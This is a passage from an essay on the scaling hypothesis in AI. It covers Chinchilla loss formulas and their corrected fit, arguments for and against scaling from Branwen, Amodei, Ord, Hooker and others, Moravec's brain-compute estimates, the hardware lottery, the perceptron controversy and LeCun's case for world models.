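- **B / D^β** is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the second term is 406.4 / 1,148, or 0.35, and the third is 410.7 / 766, or 0.54. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens needs 100 times the compute. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13.

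| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to the first row | Loss above E | Total loss | Total loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.89 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.44 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1 million | 0.11 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above E, the only part that training can reduce. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity falls from 13 in the first row to 8 in the second, and at E it would be about 5. The formula predicts the second model's loss to two decimal places, but it has no term for any ability, so we can't use it to work out whether that model can do long division.

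The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The original constants fitted these points badly. Hoffmann's group had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the billions, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the original fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on dividing a compute budget holds up well.

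The two fits predict nearly the same loss in the first two rows, which lie within the range of models that Hoffmann's group trained, but they diverge beyond that range. In the last row, the original constants leave 0.11 of reducible loss and the corrected ones leave only 0.06, a difference of almost a factor of two.

### Why better prediction might need intelligence

Neither formula gives a reason to expect a good predictor of text to be intelligent. Branwen's essay contains the fullest argument that it would be. A network in training first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together, then grammar. He measures this progress in bits per character, another unit of loss. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits, and knowing the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces it to about 5. The network's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits. People score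 about 0.7.

The later gains are tiny on average because the mistakes they correct are rare. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. But to remove the last errors, a model would have to keep track of which characters are still alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and what each person in a scene believes about the others. If Branwen is right, a model has to learn most of what we call thinking at the flat end of the curve, and small reductions in loss there could matter more than large ones earlier.

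He called the most ambitious version of this idea the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed to DeepMind a weaker hypothesis, that researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind and then scale each one.

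Branwen admitted that the argument from prediction had never convinced him by itself. An ideal predictor would have to be intelligent, but a real network might need more text than exists, do nothing but memorise facts, or have a design that could never handle abstraction. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively that this ability would appear at GPT-3's size, and that nobody could say what the next model would learn.

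### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had written a broader version in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *Dario Amodei* (2026) what the scaling hypothesis had become, Amodei replied that he still held the same one. He said that clever new techniques matter little and listed seven things that matter more: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the numbers stable during training.

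Predicting text is one such objective and reaching a goal for a reward is another, so the hypothesis covers RL as well as pretraining. Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. Amodei replied that Anthropic was seeing the same scaling in RL as it had in pretraining, on a wide variety of tasks. He also compared RL with the early GPT models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did not do well on other kinds, but GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expected RL to follow the same path as it moved from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

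Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and said his confidence had been about 50% when he first saw models improve with scale in 2019. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His estimate carries some weight because he sees results that outsiders do not, but he also runs a company whose business depends on this progress continuing.

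Patel also raised with Amodei an objection that he associated with Sutton, who is sceptical of language models. A system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Someone who accepts *The Bitter Lesson* can therefore still think that the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that models need far more examples than people do, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably does not matter. He suggested that training is partly a substitute for evolution, since a network starts from random weights and a brain does not.

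Amodei's hypothesis is hard to test because his list is long. If a large model disappoints, a supporter can blame the breadth of its data or the choice of objective, and can count almost any new form of training as a better objective. Kaplan's law had only a few quantities, so Hoffmann's group could show that part of it was wrong.

### From falling loss to general intelligence

To get from the measured curves to general intelligence, supporters need at least four premises:

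1. Loss will keep falling along the fitted curve as compute and data increase.
2. Developers will be able to obtain the compute, data and money.
3. As loss falls, models will gain the abilities that general intelligence requires.
4. They will gain the last of these before the loss reaches its floor or the resources run out.

The first premise has the best support, but only within the range researchers have measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why the loss of language models follows a power law. Without an explanation, nobody can calculate where the law should stop holding. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight bend in their results, so a line through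 their smallest models gave different predictions from a line through their largest. Achieving the predicted improvement also takes skill, and *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's account, warns that getting better results from a bigger model is less simple than people now assume.

The second premise has held so far, but it is a forecast about the economy. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was buying less compute than some rivals because, as Amodei explained, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

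The third premise rests on an observed pattern, not a formula. GPT-3 had a lower loss than GPT-2 and could do more, and supporters expect this pattern to continue. A doubter can accept the whole loss curve and still reject this premise. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay written after GPT-3, begins its reconstruction of the enthusiasts' argument with the premise that loss will keep falling. It predicted that larger models would produce text that sounds more like abstract reasoning without being smart in any way that GPT-2 was not.

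The fourth premise is an assumption. To test it, we would need to know the loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent, but nobody knows that value, and it may not exist.

### Lower loss and greater ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the third premise in their 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*. They argued that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, and that no comparable law describes what a model can do, which is what users care about. They also expected developers to run short of good training data, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

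Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that supporters of scaling make a falsifiable claim when they say error falls as a power of compute, since a large model could miss the curve. But they consider the claim that new abilities will emerge as error falls unfalsifiable, because its supporters do not say which abilities will emerge or when, and so can count any new ability as a success.

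Supporters reply that they don't need a law. People used steam engines to pump mines long before they had thermodynamics, and a repeated pattern is evidence even if nobody can put an equation to it. That is reasonable, although each repetition is much stronger evidence for the next step than for the final step to general intelligence. But if nothing predicts which abilities come with lower loss, we can't be confident that scaling will succeed or that it will fail, so the objection doesn't justify "virtually no chance" either. In a later essay with a co-author, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious about the near future and called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

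### The cost of each further gain

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the curves but thinks they are bad news. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts from Kaplan's exponent for compute. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, then halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. This looks like steady progress because researchers plot both loss and compute on logarithmic scales. Ord notes that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and that in most of life we would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but on his account they don't change the exponent, so halving the loss still takes about a million times as much compute.

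He told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once at this price, and that one more halving would probably mean "game over".

Ord's factor of a million depends on which quantity is halved. Under Kaplan's law, compute can reduce the whole loss. Hoffmann's formula separates out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the rest halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Ord argues that Hoffmann's results look even worse than Kaplan's because the line bends on a logarithmic graph, but an irreducible part such as E would bend the line even if the rest kept shrinking at a constant rate. Halving only the reducible part takes far less compute than Ord's figure, though the requirement still rises steeply, since three halvings take a million times the compute.

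Ord himself gives the main reply, which is that early supporters of scaling were impressed because spending could still grow so much. A large company could afford even a model thousands of times more expensive than any before it, and a system that could do half of all human work would be worth almost any price. Small improvements in loss might also produce large increases in revenue, which would pay for the next model. Or the models might become good enough to find better algorithms themselves. All of these are possible, but they are claims about economics and future abilities, which the scaling laws don't cover.

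In later comments, Ord raised a different worry about RL, that it works mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check and that companies care enough about to train on heavily. Progress on benchmarks may therefore overstate progress on other tasks, which is directly relevant to Amodei's expectation that RL will generalise.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. She had already asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports her main examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having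 only 4.5% as many parameters. She also found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

However, a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3 8B as trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter, against fewer than two per parameter for GPT-3. By the estimate 6 × N × D, Llama-3 8B took more than twice the compute of GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters. Hoffmann's formula predicts nearly the same loss for both: 1.95 for Llama-3 8B and 2.00 for GPT-3 with the published constants, or 2.02 and 2.01 with the corrected ones. Developers train small models for so long because small models cost less to use afterwards.

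This answers Hooker only in part. Falcon 180B took several times more compute to train than Llama-3 8B and still did worse, so better data and better methods must explain that result. Her examples do little to weaken the claim that more compute helps a given method. But they do count against attributing all recent progress to more compute, because some of it came from people finding better ways to use the same compute.

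### When curves flatten

Critics often say that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that this is technically true but says it doesn't help predict whether AI will level off before or after some high level of ability. One of his examples is solar power, where forecasters predicted a slowdown year after year while installations kept climbing.

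Epidemics show why the early part of a growth curve is a poor guide to where it will level off. Suppose a disease starts with one patient and cases at first double every week, in a town of 1,000 people and in a city of a million. In a simple sigmoid model, the town has 31 cases after five weeks and the city has 32. After ten weeks the town has 506 and the city 1,023, and after fifteen the town has 970 and the city nearly 32,000. A doctor with only the first five weeks of case counts could not tell which place she was in. She could predict the disease's eventual spread much better from the size of the population.

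Alexander is discussing ability over time, whereas Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves relate loss to compute, with diminishing returns from the start. Ability has kept rising quickly because developers have improved their algorithms and multiplied their compute, by about four times a year on the estimate Ord uses. Estimating how long they can continue is the equivalent of counting the population in an epidemic. Ord lists electricity, chip production, training data and money as the limits. Anyone who expects a plateau soon should say which of these will run out and when, while those who expect general intelligence first have to show that the compute still to come would be enough. Rapid growth so far doesn't show this, just as the first five weeks of an epidemic are no better at revealing a high ceiling than a low one.

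## The view that past projects failed for lack of resources

If ability depends on compute as closely as supporters of scaling believe, programs on very weak machines never had much chance, and their failures are little evidence against the ideas behind them. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this case long before anyone had measured a scaling law. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he worked on stereoscopic vision, which judges depth by comparing two views, and found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even this basic task. Moravec (1976) estimated in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that the computers in leading AI laboratories had about a millionth of the processing power of a human nervous system. He thought this gap distorted the whole field and helped explain its disappointing progress.

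Moravec compared AI with the history of flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines found it heartbreakingly difficult. With enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly", and engineers can then improve the wings by experiment. He believed that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but lacked the computing power to run them. They spent their time looking for solutions that needed less power, often without evidence that these existed.

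### How far short the machines were

Moravec reached his factor of a million in two ways, the first of which started from vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image ten times a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture a sixteenth of that size, or 160 seconds for a full image. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

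His second method measured how much a system can change in a second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to switch a thousand times a second. This gives 40 trillion bits a second, compared with at most about 10 million for the PDP-10. Several people usually shared the machine, and their programming languages wasted much of its speed, so one user might get only 10,000 bits a second.

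Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave a more careful derivation, in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

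The third step is the weakest. Anders Sandberg objected in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is highly specialised and may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would imply 1 to 10 million MIPS. When he instead counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that evolution can choose two small neurons as easily as one large one.

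Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion, using special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

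Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how his own estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's work rose over the years. In 1974 he thought it would take a trillion operations a second, which an effort the size of the Apollo programme might reach in ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10 trillion, and by 1998 it was 100 trillion, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach by about 2030. This last hardware forecast has held up well. A graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600 can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

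Buying that card does not give anyone a human-level mind, and Moravec foresaw part of the reason. He expected factories to train robot programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones that would run them, so brain-sized compute was only the requirement for running an already trained program.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

An obvious objection to Moravec is that computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990 while AI seemed to make no progress. He replied that AI researchers did not get the faster computers.

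| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a supercomputer of 1998 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About a million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
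| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Over the same period, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. AI researchers used their share of the gain to buy cheaper machines for more people, so the power available to any one program barely changed. After 1990 that power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

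Chess was the main exception to the freeze in computing power, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily for forty years while most of AI did not. Moravec credits a few good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. This is close to a natural experiment, because one branch of the field got the compute that the others lacked.

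The economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields looked limited by computer speed. These researchers chose problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge they still had to enter. So evidence from chess can't show that faster machines would have helped them.

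Hanson also suggested that if compute really set the pace, funders could dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers would reach human-level AI in year 20. If funders kept only ten and spent the savings on computers, the necessary computing power would arrive in year 14, but he did not think ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He still held that compute set the pace under the conditions of the time. His answer makes skilled people a second scarce resource, so it's harder to tell whether a lack of compute or a lack of skilled people held a project back.

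### McCarthy's test

John McCarthy, one of the field's founders and Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He denied that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, but allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

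McCarthy then proposed a test. He calculated from Moravec's own figures that a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec had a brute-force solution to vision, he should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture, however slowly.

The test is fair for a finished method, since a slow computer running a correct program eventually gets the right answer. It is much less fair for a method that still has to be developed, because a researcher who waits two days for each result can make fewer than 200 attempts a year. Slow machines hold back learning programs even more, because these programs must process every example many times. The 2012 ImageNet network went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, which would take more than half a million years at 44 hours a picture. This comparison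 is only illustrative, since the two programs do different amounts of work per picture. Slow machines are therefore a better excuse for failing to learn or to discover a method than for failing to carry out a method someone claims to have.

### Forecasts from brain-sized compute

Others built on the idea that human-level AI becomes possible roughly when computers match the brain's computing power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared several estimates of that power with the growth of hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

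Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed forecast of this kind in 2020, in a report usually called Bio Anchors. She forecast "transformative AI", and explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the term is defined by its effect on the world and deliberately leaves open what sort of system causes it. Unlike Moravec, she asked how much compute it would take to train such a system. She made several guesses from biology. The most natural started from the human brain's processing power, and the most extreme from the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. She weighted the guesses, projected how fast developers' compute would grow, and got a date in the 2050s.

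Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026. She had roughly predicted the huge rise in spending on data centres, but mostly erred by underestimating how fast methods would improve. She expected effective compute, the amount of calculation multiplied by how efficiently programs use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI measured growth of 10.7-fold a year, with compute rising 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by only 30% a year. She had based this number largely on one study of image classifiers, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

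Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate and 12 years at the measured rate. When a later analyst put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030. The review confirms that effective compute can be measured and that it grew, but it doesn't confirm that any of the biological guesses gives the right amount of compute.

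Cotra's mistake is also relevant to why older projects failed. In the years she tried to predict, better methods contributed nearly as much to progress as more hardware did. Whether a failed project's computer was to blame therefore depends partly on how much of the later improvement came from better hardware.

### The hardware lottery

Moravec treated computing power as a single quantity. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued that the type of machine also matters, because a chip runs some operations more efficiently than others. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

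If one layer of a neural network has 1,000 units and each receives 1,000 inputs, the computer must do a million multiplications and add up the results for each unit. This is a matrix multiplication, and none of the million products depends on any other. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is designed to carry out any sequence of complicated instructions, and it passes data to and from memory through one narrow channel. It is ideal for a program that follows a long chain of if-then rules, but it has to calculate the network's million products one after another. Video games have to calculate the colour of every point on the screen, so a graphics processor, or GPU, is designed to do many simple operations at the same time, which also suits neural networks very well.

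Hooker compares two projects that trained networks to recognise cats. In 2012 one group used 16,000 CPU cores. A year later another did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

An idea that doesn't suit common hardware can come to look wrong through a series of reasonable decisions. Researchers test it on the machines they have, and it performs badly. They move to ideas that perform better, so nobody writes convenient software for the first one. Designing a new chip typically costs $30 to $80 million and takes two to three years, and no company will spend that on an idea with few users. Newcomers then find an approach with poor results, awkward tools and no community, and conclude that people have tried it and it doesn't work.

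Hooker's earliest example is the programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough, and engineers rediscovered many of its principles a century later. Her software example is the long dominance of Lisp and Prolog, languages that handled logical expressions well and so favoured symbolic AI. People found it cumbersome to build neural networks in them and mostly wrote their own programs in lower-level languages.

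The Connection Machine, a 1980s computer with thousands of small processors, is harder to classify because accounts differ on whether the problem was its design or its lack of power. Hooker lists it among machines designed to favour logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks. A co-founder of the company that built it told Web of Stories that people did use it for neural networks but that it was thousands of times too slow. Moravec blamed the type of machine after trying to run a robot's mapping program on one in 1992. The processors took so long to exchange data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer.

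Today's hardware may be holding back other ideas. Capsule networks, a design for recognising objects from different angles, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. Mince and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested how well machine-learning software works when moved to a different type of chip. A software library could lose more than 40% of its key functions, and some functions that still worked became too slow to be useful.

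None of this shows that capsule networks would succeed on a chip made for them, and Hooker does not claim that they would. She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Suitable hardware and software do not guarantee success either. Symbolic AI had both for decades, and in Hooker's judgement it has yet to succeed.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Neural networks are Hooker's main example, and the one supporters of this view cite most often. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron, an early neural network, on an IBM 704. After about 50 attempts, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was funding the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

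A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. When it makes a mistake, the learning rule raises or lowers the weights of the active inputs. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights solves a task, this rule will find one.

Minsky and Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that for some simple tasks no such weights exist. The easiest example is to give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Calling the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the perceptron must meet four conditions:

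- With both inputs off, the total is 0, so θ must be at least 0.
- With only the first on, *w*₁ must be greater than θ.
- With only the second on, *w*₂ must be greater than θ.
- With both on, *w*₁ + *w*₂ must not be greater than θ.

The second and third conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, contradicting the fourth. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons that receive a picture through a set of detectors. For instance, such a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector receives input from all the points in the picture.

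A faster computer would not change a proof like this, so the perceptron did not fail here for lack of resources. But a network with one extra layer can solve the two-input task. One hidden unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. They wrote that they expected the extension to be "sterile", but they did not prove it.

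The judgement was defensible at the time. Rosenblatt's rule corrects weights that feed directly into the output, but nobody in the 1960s had a good way to work out which hidden weight caused an error. Researchers lacked a method for training hidden weights as well as a fast computer.

### How the controversy ended

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were finished. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1996) argued that this official interpretation came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authority and system for distributing resources. People working in the area could read the proofs in quite different ways. Olazaran notes that the field rewrote its official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

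In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) traced how the argument ended for three groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had struggled to train networks with several layers, and turned to adaptive filters for signal processing, where a single layer was useful. A group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to symbolic methods for controlling a robot. Rosenblatt carried on with little money until he died in 1971. Only Rosenblatt's case fits the account of a researcher whom funders abandoned.

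Papert (1988), in an essay that The Daily Papert reprints as *One AI or Many?*, told the popular version as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences lived in harmony until "Lord DARPA", the US Defense Department's research agency, arrived with the most money in the kingdom. The artificial sister, who built her models out of computer programs, wanted the money for herself and sent Minsky and Papert to kill her natural sister, who studied the brain. Papert thought the tale was too simple, but he admitted that he and Minsky had felt some hostility and had disliked seeing money and effort go into perceptrons. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondary account, says that Olazaran quotes a Navy official on how much less the Navy gave Rosenblatt than DARPA gave symbolic AI.

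### From backpropagation to the 2012 network

Backpropagation supplied the missing training method. It replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing output with a smooth function, so a small change to any weight makes a small, calculable change to the error. Several people found it independently, and historians disagree about who was first. Hooker gives dates of 1963, 1976 and 1988. Hinton and two colleagues popularized it in a 1986 paper.

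Networks with several layers could now learn the two-input task easily, yet most researchers had lost interest again by the 1990s. *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton's 2015 slides, says that backpropagation had not seemed able to make good use of many layers. Convolutional networks were an exception, because their design partly made up for the shortage of compute. They apply the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so they have far fewer weights to learn. According to Communications of the ACM, they succeeded on the weak computers of the time because each detector processed a window of perhaps 100 pixels instead of millions.

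Resource shortages explain this second failure far better than the first, though they account for only two of Hinton's four reasons. One of the other two was badly chosen starting weights, which he and two colleagues improved in 2006 with layer-by-layer training. According to his slides, this stage of training helps most when labelled data is scarce and is less necessary when data is plentiful, so here too a method was making up for a scarce resource.

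AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet network, had the labelled pictures and graphics processors that earlier projects had lacked. Besides its newer non-linearity, it used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during each training step so that they can't rely too much on one another. Its core was still a convolutional network trained with backpropagation, an approach from the 1980s.

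Its results include a small test of resources alone. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, the figure in Hinton's slides. Adding two more networks that had first trained on a larger collection of images gave the winning 15.3%. Even the single network would have beaten the runner-up easily. We can tell from these figures that additional compute and data helped, but not how the 1986 version would have done with the same two processors.

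### When funders bring about the failure they predict

Money and compute are different resources, and a project can lack either one. Between 1960 and 1990 much faster computers existed, but AI researchers could not afford them. Moravec explains that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, had led American funders to keep supporting AI at a moderate level in case it suddenly worked. By 1970 the field looked less promising, and military research budgets fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. The main centres survived on small grants and used ageing equipment for most of the decade. Funders' doubts about AI thus helped keep researchers on machines too weak for them to disprove those doubts.

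Lighthill's 1973 report had a similar effect in Britain, where the research council cut its support for AI. The University of Edinburgh group behind Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy boat or car from a jumbled heap of parts, lost much of its funding. British robotics then produced less, as one would expect whether Lighthill was right or wrong, so the decline is not evidence for his verdict. His argument about combinatorial explosion may still have been sound.

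The same caution applies to neural networks after 1969. If funders and senior researchers steer people away from an approach, a shortage of good results in the next fifteen years is only weak evidence against it. But the funders weren't necessarily wrong to drop it. They have to choose between proposals with incomplete evidence, and some of the approaches they drop are dead ends. Some well-funded projects have also failed.

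Money also could not have bought everything that was missing. In 1990 a supercomputer did about a billion calculations a second, roughly 1,000 times as many as a typical AI researcher's machine. Even if funders had given every neural-network group a supercomputer, the groups would probably have had too little computing power by Hinton's lower estimate of the shortfall (a factor of thousands) and certainly by his higher one (millions). Funders also could not have bought a million labelled photographs in 1986, before the web made it practical to collect them. Generous funding might have brought the breakthrough forward by some years, but not to 1986.

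### Better machines and better methods

The history of neural networks doesn't show that resources alone caused their success, because methods and computers improved over the same years. Between the perceptron and AlexNet, researchers added hidden layers, backpropagation, convolution, a new non-linearity and dropout. A network without hidden layers can't solve the two-input task on any computer, but the other improvements would have had far less effect without GPUs and labelled images.

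Supporters of the resource view can answer that better machines helped people find better methods. Researchers choose a non-linearity or starting weights largely by trying many options, and they can try far more when a training run takes hours instead of months. Moravec saw the same thing in programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS the good ones used hand-designed feature detectors, and above 100 MIPS programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples.

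If more compute leads people to better methods, the hardware deserves some of the credit for those methods. But this supports only a weaker claim about failed projects, that with a faster machine the designers might have gone on to find a program that worked, not that the old program would have worked. The weaker claim could be made about almost any failed project, including those whose designers would have found nothing. To support the stronger claim, someone would have to run the old program on a modern machine with its method unchanged.

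## The view that today's methods lack a necessary component

A faster computer alone could not have overcome the perceptron's limits, and several well-known researchers think the same is true of language models. They accept that the models' successes are real, and some expect such models to form part of a general intelligence. But they believe the method lacks something that training larger models in the same way will not supply.

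Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet network and later co-founded OpenAI, wrote in November 2025 that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. Because this view allows for continued improvement, another good benchmark result does little to refute it. To test the view, we need to know what is missing, and its supporters disagree about that.

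### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. He argued at a conference in Paris that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and started a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI).

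LeCun supports this with a calculation, given in ITHome's Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, which is 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes a token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through sight. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes. The child has taken in about as much data as the model without reading any of the text, and LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how objects, causes and space work.

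LeCun's comparison between visual data and text is weaker than it looks. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, so a terabyte of vision may contain far less information than a terabyte of text. People who are blind from birth also acquire common sense, though they can still touch things and move around. Many large models now train on pictures as well as text, so a supporter of scaling can accept his figures and propose training on more video.

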